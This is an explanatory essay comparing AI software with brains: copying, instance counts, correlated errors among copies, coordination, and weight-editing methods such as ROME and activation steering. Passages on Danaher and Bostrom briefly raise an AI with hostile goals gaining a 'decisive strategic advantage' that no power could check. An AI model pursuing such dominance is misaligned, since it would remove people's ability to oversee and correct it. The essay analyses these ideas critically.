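# Software advantages over biological brains: copying, editing, upgrading and uneven capabilities in AI systems

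## What the comparison between brains and software claims

An AI system is a computer program, so people can save it, run it on a thousand machines at once, or change one part of it and see what happens. Nobody can do these things with a brain. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have written since the 1990s about where this difference might lead. The best-known statement is a list of ten advantages in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Writers who rely on such lists usually conclude that machines will overtake people in all mental work. How far that follows depends a good deal on how engineers build AI systems, which is less like ordinary programming than people might expect from the word "software".

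### Training, weights and instances

Most leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers, with connections from one layer to the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The network takes in text or an image as a string of numbers, then multiplies and adds layer by layer to produce an output.

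Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless. During training, the developers' software repeatedly feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which change to each weight would have reduced the error, and moves every weight a little that way. For a language model, the example is a passage of text and the desired output is whatever comes next in it. The model's skills result from these adjustments, and nobody writes them into the program by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

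Training produces a very large file of weights, which contains everything the network has learned. Anyone who has this file and a fairly short description of how the units connect has the model. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and runs it. Each running copy is called an instance, and a company with millions of customers runs many instances that share the same weights. An instance works with its current conversation, but in ordinary use the conversation does not change the weights.

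Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or tasks, such as a collection of radiological images. Some of this later training replaces the examples with a reward, a score that rises when the output is good. When a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or code, the score is called a verifiable reward.

Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way so that they can compare systems. By the end of 2025, leading models scored over 80% on one common benchmark of graduate-level science questions. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real work, partly because test questions leak into the training data and partly because many tests cover only a narrow set of tasks.

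### Bostrom's ten advantages

Five of Bostrom's advantages concern hardware and five concern software. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, reprints the passage in full.

The hardware advantages are the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and others such as reliability and lifespan. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry signals at the speed of light. Computers can also fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. Bostrom granted in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of existing machines, but argued that the machines had far more room to grow.

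The software advantages matter more here. Bostrom calls the first editability, meaning that it is easier to experiment with a program's parameters than with living tissue. Duplicability is the ability to quickly make any number of exact copies, each with everything the original has learned, whereas a newborn child has none of its parents' learned knowledge. Goal coordination is a supposed consequence of copying. Human groups waste effort because their members want different things, and a "copy clan" of near-identical programs with a common goal would avoid this. (The phrase appeared before Bostrom's book, in a draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*.) With memory sharing, a billion copies could synchronise their databases every hour, so that each had everything the others had learned. Finally, software could have new modules that support engineering or programming in the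 way that the brain's evolved structures support vision.

Bostrom's example of editability is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. He points out that one could add neurons to a chosen cortical area, or make them more excitable, and watch the result. Current AI systems are not emulations of this kind, and researchers are a long way from building one. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that computers can now simulate entire small nervous systems and simplified brains at mammalian scale. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* says that a model of the human brain's 86 billion neurons "remains out of reach".

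Someone editing a brain emulation could use a map from neuroscience, in which regions have names and at least roughly known functions. A trained language model comes with no such map. Its developers can easily overwrite its weights, but they mostly can't tell which ones to change to get a given effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the poor understanding of models' inner workings among the main obstacles to managing their risks. Bostrom's general claim still holds, since it is plainly easier to vary a parameter in software than in tissue, but the emulation example obscures the difference between being able to change a parameter and knowing what the change will do.

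### Sotala's classification

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorted much the same material under four headings two years before Bostrom's book. (An "upload" is a brain emulation.) Sotala lists greater speed, more parallel processing and more memory as the hardware advantages.

He lists better algorithms, new mental modules and changes to motivation under self-improvement. His example for algorithms is a standard problem in production planning, on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He includes motivation because people get bored and tired. An operator could save an upload in a rested state and go back to that copy whenever the running one got tired.

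Co-operation covers copying, shared goals, clearer communication and the transfer of skills. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, while a copy needs only the hardware to run it. On shared goals, Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson's account of free riding, in which too few members of a large group contribute to a common good because each gains from it whether or not they contribute. Copies with no self-interest would have no reason to free ride.

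Sotala's fourth heading, human handicaps, has no counterpart in Bostrom's list. It covers faults in human reasoning that a program might lack, such as answering an easier question in place of a hard one, or believing what is socially useful. This is the least secure of his groups for present systems because it rests on the assumption that somebody designed the mind, while a language model gets its habits from enormous amounts of human writing.

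Sotala acknowledged that the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, that copying depends on having enough machines to run the copies, and that nearly all the other advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. He thought an artificial intelligence might meet that last condition because people could build it to be understood, and it might even read its own design documents. But he also considered the possibility that intelligence is a "swiss army knife" of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, which would make improvement difficult and slow. The systems that arrived a decade later acquired their skills through training, so there are no design documents for those skills.

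### The argument in numbered steps

The following is a reconstruction of the reasoning that Bostrom's and Sotala's lists support and that later writers often take for granted, since neither Bostrom nor Sotala presents a single argument with premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers can copy a trained system cheaply, with everything it has learned.
2. They can change the system directly and quickly test what the change did.
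3. They can keep an improvement once they have made it, and share it among all the copies.
4. Brains are strong where they have dedicated machinery, meaning circuits specialised for one kind of task, and weak elsewhere.
5. Developers can give software equal support in any domain.

Conclusion: developers can raise machine capabilities everywhere, and can do so faster than human capabilities rise.

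Premises 1 to 3 are about how fast improvement can happen, and premises 4 and 5 are about how widely it can spread. Someone who accepts the claims about speed but doubts those about breadth would expect machines to improve quickly in some fields and lag in others.

Premise 1 is the most secure. Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explains why it is true in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Digital computers use a lot of energy and must be manufactured precisely so that they behave identically, which lets the same model run on any of them. Like a brain, a computer that exploited the quirks of its own analog circuits could use far less power, but what it had learned would be lost when its hardware failed, and a successor would have to learn by imitating its outputs.

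Premise 2 combines two properties, editability and experimentability, that a system can have separately. Editability concerns access to the parameters. Experimentability is the ability to reset a system, clone it, change one thing in the clone and compare it with the unaltered copy. A researcher who has no idea what a weight does can still run that comparison, so ignorance of the internals limits experimentability much less than editability. Sotala allowed that a search through many modified copies might find improvements even where nobody could derive them from theory.

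Premise 3 also has two parts, keeping improvements and sharing them. Keeping an improvement requires upgradability, which means gaining new abilities without losing old ones, and neural networks don't have it automatically. Bostrom says that sharing works well only if the minds store what they know in the same format. Identical copies of a network always do, so, as Hinton describes, thousands of them can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Networks with different structures can't do this, and Bostrom thought the first brain emulations couldn't either.

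For premise 4, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that evolution never optimised brains for science, and that people can do it only by repurposing a reasoning ability that evolved for survival. They add that developers could optimise AI researchers intensely for science, which is premise 5 applied to one domain. Sotala describes what specialised support for programming might look like, using an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Just as the visual system recognises a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light, a "codic cortex" would recognise two differently written procedures for producing the same sequence of numbers as the same piece of code.

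The argument is probably weakest at the word "any" in premise 5. Developers might be able to support whichever domain they chose but not all domains at once, because computing power is limited and automatic checks are available for mathematics and code but not for, say, business strategy. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) makes a related objection that if intelligence means the whole range of human cognitive abilities, it may be a set of fairly independent skills rather than a single quantity that can be increased. A commenter replied that this objection is weaker than it seems, because an AI could improve along several dimensions in parallel. The reply is fair, but it changes the task from raising one thing to raising many things in the right balance.

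### Possible, present and decisive

Discussions of these advantages often slide between three conclusions that need different evidence.

One claim is that software could have these advantages in principle, and there is little to be said against it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, restates the case with six advantages: speed of input and output, speed of internal processing, memory, independence from any particular machine, lossless copying, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. All six grow as computing power grows. But the report also notes that analog computation could in principle be more energy efficient than digital computation, and it discusses Neil Lawrence's suggestion that humans are forced to form deep abstractions because they communicate through a narrow channel. On this view, a machine with a wide channel might never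 need such abstractions and so might never develop them.

A second conclusion is that present systems have these advantages, which is more true of some advantages than others. Copying is routine. Training normally pools what copies have learned, but an instance working for a customer does not ordinarily add anything to the shared weights. There is no evidence of equal support across domains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on work published before December 2025, calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because the systems do very well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks.

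The third conclusion is that the advantages would be decisive. John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, gave this claim a name in a 2013 commentary on Sotala that the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, carries on its site. His "Decisive Advantage Thesis" holds that future AIs could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans. Danaher cares about it because two larger arguments depend on it. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". On Danaher's reading this requires the machine to be ahead on all the abilities that the design of intelligent machines calls for. The other argument is that an AI with hostile goals would be a catastrophe, which is alarming only if the AI is also much more powerful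 than people. He judged Sotala's advantages a reasonably powerful case but "not quite enough in themselves", because someone still has to show that they are advantages of the right kind. (Bostrom's own phrase, "decisive strategic advantage", means something stronger: a position in which no power on Earth could stop the AI from doing as it pleased.)

Being easy to copy is an advantage for an AI, but it may be far from a decisive one. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from spreading a job over *n* processors, when only a fraction *f* of the job can be split up, as 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If each copy of an AI counts as a processor and 90% of a research project can be split, a thousand copies finish it a little under ten times faster than one copy would, and even a million copies don't reach ten times. Sotala also gives the standard reply that people with more processors tend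 to take on bigger problems, so the part that can't be split becomes a smaller share of the whole.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the point more precisely for AI research. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Adding more copies of a model is like increasing its efficiency. Efficiency alone would sustain progress if enough copies of a weaker model could replace a stronger one, but the paper calls that assumption implausible for AI research. The tasks that AI can't yet do eventually hold up the rest, so the slower of the two kinds of improvement limits the rate of progress. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects more broadly that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers rely on assumptions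 about growth that they do not adequately support. Neither objection challenges the claim that software is easy to copy.

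## Copying a trained system

Copying a neural network means copying its file of weights. Going by the figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights, takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight, small enough to fit on an ordinary portable drive.

Running a copy of a trained system costs more than making one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, bases its calculations on racks of 72 linked chips. But one rack can serve hundreds of users from a single loaded set of weights, so a new instance often needs only some memory for its own conversation, not another copy of the weights.

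A thousand copies of a system can do a thousand separate jobs at once, but if a job has a thousand steps and each depends on the one before, only a faster system will finish it sooner. Forecasts often combine many copies with faster thinking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. For separate jobs, that is equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed, but on a long chain of dependent steps, the million fast copies would finish 50 times faster.

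Being able to copy a system also doesn't mean the copies will share what they learn later. If one copy spends a month learning the habits of a customer's accounts department, the others won't have that knowledge unless somebody finds a way to pass it on.

### Paying for training once

A hospital that wants a hundred radiologists needs a hundred people to go through medical school, and when they retire it needs a hundred more. Every new worker needs the two or three decades of upbringing that Sotala describes. People can copy books about as cheaply as model weights, but a reader still needs years to learn from textbooks how to read a scan.

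The developer of a model pays for training once, and each further instance adds only the cost of running it. If a training run costs $1 billion (a round number for illustration), the training cost per instance is $5,000 with 200,000 instances and $500 with two million.

In *Train once, deploy many*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that the ability to copy a trained model justifies spending far more on training it than anyone could spend on educating one person. Developers commonly use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, while running one instance takes only a few dozen. They also argue that an economy of AI workers would have increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling its resources would more than double its output.

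Their argument uses two assumptions. Let *T* be the computing power used to train the model and *I* the computing power used to run it. The first assumption is that, with the same training, doubling *I* doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. The second is that a developer can cut *T* by a factor of *x* and get the same output by multiplying *I* by *x*^*c*, where *c* is a constant. Developers can already make this kind of trade, for example by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which adds to the computing power used in training but reduces the amount needed for each answer.

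Under the second assumption, the developer can cut training to one unit and get the same output with *I* × *T*^*c* units of running. By the first assumption, output is therefore proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. A developer with twice as many chips can double both *T* and *I*, which multiplies output by 2^(1+*c*). Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty, so output would increase about fourfold.

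Human economies can have increasing returns too, because more people produce more ideas and everyone can use each idea. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers would have this advantage and could also be copied.

They acknowledge that the trade between training and running usually works over only a few orders of magnitude, and that for any given task, more training probably stops helping beyond some point. They also leave out the fall in prices that would follow a large rise in output. I doubt the first assumption more than the second, because it implies that the millionth copy is as useful as the first. That is nearly true when the copies are answering separate customers' questions.

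### From one training run to 200,000 instances

A short calculation gives an idea of how many instances a developer could run on the machines that trained the model.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer does about two operations for each weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, because the computer also has to work out how each weight should change. A model with *N* weights and *D* tokens of training text therefore needs about 6*ND* operations to train and about 2*N* operations to generate one token. (In many current models only some of the weights work on any one token, and *N* counts just those.)

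Dividing 6*ND* by 2*N* cancels out the size of the model and leaves 3*D*. So in the time training took, the same chips could generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on.

Suppose that *D* is 30 trillion and training took 100 days. The cluster could then generate 90 trillion tokens in another 100 days (8.64 million seconds), or about 10.4 million tokens a second. If each instance writes 50 tokens a second, that is roughly 200,000 instances.

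This estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If the developer had spread the same training over nine months, it would have needed only a smaller cluster, which could run about 77,000 instances. Nine months is realistic, since Epoch AI found that the length of leading training runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and it considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic.

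The calculation also counts only arithmetic, but much of the work of generating text is moving data. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips must fetch the weights and a stored record of the conversation from memory. The arithmetic units are idle for part of that time. Epoch AI built a more detailed estimate for Kimi K2.6 and adjusted it to fit 111 test runs of the model's predecessor on real hardware. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, which lowered the estimated output of one rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

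Input length matters even more. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest generation of chips, as installed worldwide at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. At 50 tokens a second per instance, the chips could run 400 million instances with the shorter input or 10 million with the longer one. AI agents (models that work through a long task using tools such as a browser or a code editor) tend to need long inputs.

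Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the common assumption that a company will train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of instances of it on the same cluster. A company that used the whole cluster to run instances would have no computing power left to train a successor or run experiments, and it presumably wanted the digital researchers for that work.

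### Estimates of how many instances could run

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to work out how many human workers OpenAI's machines could match, counting only tasks that AI could already do. They estimated the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, at 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day based on OpenAI's hardware for running models, and at about 20 trillion based on the number of messages people were sending. Their median estimate was 19 trillion.

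To convert tokens into an equivalent number of human workers, one has to decide how many tokens equal a day's work. Denain and colleagues give several ways to do this, with very different results.

| What counts as one worker | Resulting number of workers |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day, from a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute for eight hours | 80 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day, from GPT-5's token use on software tasks with known human times | 2.4 to 24 million |
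| The computing power of one brain, put at 10^15 operations a second | About 100,000 |

They combined the first two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, which rules out very little. The third row uses an older method, dividing computing power by an estimate of what a brain uses, and the result is far lower. I wouldn't put much weight on any of these numbers as a headcount, but they show that the answer depends as much on the definition of a worker as on the number of chips.

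Newer estimates are larger. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open models. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

All of these are estimates of capacity. Figures for actual use are in tokens, and converting them into instances requires another guess. Google said in 2026 that it was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second. If its models read eight tokens for every one they write, as Epoch AI assumes, they write about 130 million a second, which is the output of 2.6 million instances running continuously at 50 tokens a second. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process about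 5 billion tokens a second, or 11 million instances on the same assumptions. Many of these are probably writing short search summaries, so calling them 11 million workers would be an exaggeration.

By Epoch AI's rough indicators, demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold. If this continues, the number of copies at work will depend on the supply of chips, even though the weights are easy to copy. Denain and colleagues still see a large difference from human labour, because nobody can double the human population in a year, while companies have been doubling their stocks of AI chips.

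### What another copy adds

A second copy of a trained system can do a second job if the jobs are separate. If many copies work on the same problem, how much the extra copies help depends on what the problem requires.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts give 95%. So even if a model almost always fails on a single attempt, a developer can make at least one success very likely by running it many times, without further training. Identical copies can produce different attempts because the software normally chooses each token partly at random, using probabilities that the network calculates.

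The 1% chance has to apply to each problem, though. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99 also scores 1%, but it still solves only one after 300 attempts at each. It has the same average score as a model with a 1% chance on every problem, but only the second model would solve more problems with more copies.

Someone or something also has to identify the successful attempts. With a verifiable reward, such as a set of software tests, a computer can check 300 attempts and pick out one that works. If no such check exists, a person has to find the about three correct answers among the 300.

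A poor check can be almost as bad as none. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of the 300 attempts, it would accept about three correct answers and fifteen wrong ones, so an accepted answer has about a one in six chance of being correct. Running 3,000 attempts would produce ten times as many of both without changing that chance. Copying therefore helps most in fields with reliable automatic checks.

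More attempts also can't replace sensible guesses when there are too many possibilities to try. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers the idea that a company with enough chips could run every possible AI experiment and keep the best result. Even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Writing them all down using today's storage would take a structure so big that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

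### A million copies can count as two

People often consult several experts because the experts' mistakes partly cancel out. Consulting several copies of one model works less well, and a formula gives the difference.

Suppose that *n* judges each estimate some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of all *n* estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. With *m* fully independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

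*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.5, ten judges count as 1.8 and a million count as just under two. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is ten. After the first few copies, lowering the correlation helps far more than adding judges. A user might try to lower it by giving the copies different evidence or by asking a different model, although two models that learned from much the same text may well share many mistakes.

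For copies of current models, ρ depends on the question. If a model has learned a false answer and assigns it high probability, every copy will make the same error and ρ will be close to 1. If two answers are about equally likely, the random choice of tokens makes the copies disagree and ρ will be lower. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls the biases of today's models highly correlated across instances and considers this a severe limitation, though he gives no figure. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

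Trammell expects the problem to shrink because neural networks are much more malleable than brains. Developers should eventually be able to fine-tune copies in different directions and build teams whose members think more differently from one another than people do. This prediction seems plausible, but human teams get their variety without anyone planning it, because the years of separate upbringing and schooling that make people so expensive to train also lead them to make different mistakes.

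### Copies as researchers

Much of the interest in copying comes from the idea that a company could run millions of AI researchers and have them improve AI. Sotala's use of Amdahl's law, in which the part of a job that can't be split limits the speedup, gives one reason for caution. Trammell adds that a second research team contributes nothing new if it makes the same discoveries as the first, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of goods. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

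Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would speed this up by letting them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts Anthropic's work on coordinating teams of agents among them. In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

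The pace of progress after AI takes over AI research then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, progress accelerates as in the usual models. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, research may settle at a higher growth rate.

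Computing power for experiments is another limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which researchers and computing power can partly replace each other. With the setting it discusses, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. A hand calculation gives a similar number. If the two inputs have equal weight and the formula's substitution parameter is −0.2, the researchers' term drops out as their number goes to infinity, leaving (1/2)^(−1/0.2) = 2^5 = 32 times the current pace. A thirtyfold speedup would still be enormous, and the limit depends heavily on the parameter, which nobody knows precisely.

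OpenAI reports that its agents are succeeding at increasingly complex research tasks, but says the overall pace of research probably won't increase as quickly as the agents' measured performance, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

Trammell writes that the effect of parallel work on AI research "has barely been studied". He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some group size, the extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or interfere with one another. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see whether that size changes. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of crowding from the fact that any line of research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

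### Bostrom's copy clan

Bostrom's claim that a copy clan would avoid the coordination problems of human groups is partly convincing. Many human organisations lose effort to rivalry and free riding, and spend months training newcomers. Trammell notes that new instances can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without education or onboarding. AI systems doing research would also presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competitor. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

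But members of a group can have exactly the same goal and still coordinate badly. Suppose that a hundred copies face a list of a hundred tasks and can't communicate. If they all reason identically from the same context, they may all start on the same task. If each picks a task at random, they cover about 63 of them, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts, and the rest go undone because some copies duplicate each other's work. Numbering the copies and the tasks solves this, since copy 17 can take task 17. However, somebody has to make the numbered list, and the scheme works because it gives the copies different instructions.

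Copies of a trained system have the same weights, but their contexts diverge once they begin work, and this can make coordination difficult. Two instances might edit the same program without seeing each other's changes and produce parts that don't fit together, even if both are cooperative and well trained. To work well together, they need much the same things that human programmers need, such as an up-to-date record of who has changed what.

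Copies with identical weights can have different goals. Bostrom's argument assumes that copies share a goal, which would be true of a program whose goals were entirely in its weights. But much of what today's models try to do comes from their instructions. A buyer and a seller could each use an instance of the same model to negotiate a price, and if both instances followed their instructions, they would work against each other. A company could accidentally create a milder conflict by telling one instance to cut its computing bill and another to make its website faster.

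A developer can fine-tune the copies in different directions to make their errors less correlated, but they will then no longer be exact copies and may also come to disagree about what to do, which would weaken the clan. The developer could keep the goals fixed and vary only the methods, but that requires changing one part of what a network has learned without disturbing another.

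## Editing a trained system

To make copies that share a goal but use different methods, a developer has to change one part of what a network has learned and leave the rest alone. A few lines of code can set any weight in the file to an exact value in seconds, but the developer also has to know which weights to change and what values to give them.

A system is editable if people can change its parameters or structure directly, rather than only by teaching it. The term conflates write access, which a model's developers have in full, with knowledge of what a change will do, which is only partial. Developers are in a similar position to someone editing a Hungarian novel without knowing Hungarian, who can alter any letter but will make the book worse with almost any change.

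### Ways to change a model

Before training, developers choose how many layers the network has, what text it learns from and what later training will reward. These choices affect everything the model does, but they give developers only coarse control, and seeing the result may take a whole training run.

Fine-tuning is quicker and requires no knowledge of the weights, but the developer specifies only the examples. Many different changes to the network might fit those examples, and training produces one that nobody chose.

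Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and takes fewer computing resources than retraining them all. Each layer contains matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. For a matrix *W*, the software trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and as many columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so together they hold about 524,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The product *BA* is as large as *W*, but it can change the layer's output in only 32 independent directions.

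Developers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In activation steering, the software adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to one layer's activations at every token. The activations *h* become *h* + *sv*, where *v* is the vector and *s* sets the strength. One way to find a vector for honesty is to record the activations on honest and dishonest answers and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. If *s* is too large, the model writes nonsense. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adjusted the strength for each vector so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

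The method closest to what people probably imagine by "editing" is to find where the network stores a fact and rewrite it there.

### Rewriting one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited facts stored in trained language models using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The models were tiny by present standards, but many later editing methods build on the same idea.

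"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring one internal state to its value from the run without noise, to see which state brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

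ROME treats one matrix *W* in that part as a key–value store. Each key is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying *W* by a key gives a value, a second list that encodes the information the model retrieves about the subject. If the columns of *K* are all the keys the layer uses and the columns of *V* are their values, then *WK* ≈ *V*.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the software goes through these steps.

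1. It finds the key *k* by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle" and averaging the activations at the last token.
2. It searches for a value *v* that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the thing in Paris is still a tower.
3. It looks for a new matrix *W*′ that gives exactly the new value for the new key, *W*′*k* = *v*, while changing the values of the other keys as little as possible.

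The last step has an exact solution:

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

*C* is *KK*ᵀ, a table of how the numbers in ordinary keys vary together, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying *k* by *C*⁻¹, the inverse of *C*, steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column, the gap between the value the developer wants and the value the layer gives now, divided by a single number that sets the scale. Multiplying a column by a row produces a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, which gives the method its name.

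Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives the intended value, because the scale cancels and leaves *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*. For any other key *q*, the value shifts by a fraction of the gap *v* − *Wk*. That fraction is (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q* divided by (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*. Suppose keys have only two numbers, *C* makes no difference, and *k* is (1, 0). The edit doesn't affect a landmark with the key (0, 1), but it shifts the value for one with the key (0.6, 0.8) by 60% of the gap, which may also move the model's output for that landmark toward Paris.

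The spillover from a single edit was small when Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was reworded. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. However, the edits worked in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark, and changing that takes a second edit.

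### Whether direct edits hold

An edited model can easily pass a test that only requires it to rate the new answer above the old one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods by asking models ordinary questions they had previously got wrong. On one model, the edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, while earlier work had reported about 96%.

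Much of the difference came from how earlier researchers had scored the answers. Their software fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so one wrong word couldn't lead to another, and it cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. An edited model that gave the right name and then added something false got full marks. ROME's score on that model was 95.5% under the old method and 58.5% under the new one. A simple form of fine-tuning did slightly better, at 61.1%.

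When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, performance fell much further, to about 10%. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the damage to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices. The model's general abilities depend on these directions, and repeated edits gradually distort them.

This looks more like an engineering problem than a fundamental limit, though. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares making 10,000 edits one by one with making them all in a single calculation. The single calculation still works at that number, while the one-by-one methods perform far worse, so the number of new facts can't be the main cause of the failure. The paper also derives a step-by-step procedure that gives exactly the same weights as the single calculation. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that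 the methods that keep working over long sequences share a normalisation step, which keeps successive changes small and nearly independent. Removing this step made performance collapse at once. *HiEdit* (2026) shows examples of correct answers after 20,000 edits, where older methods produced garbled text or had lost the earlier edits.

Progress is uneven. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the proposed method's overall score on a model with 8 billion weights fell to 59.2% after 40 successive edits. Many of the edits in this literature also change only a single trivia answer, such as which river a particular ferry crosses. A company correcting its model's information about a drug needs the change to reach dosages, interactions and advice to patients as well.

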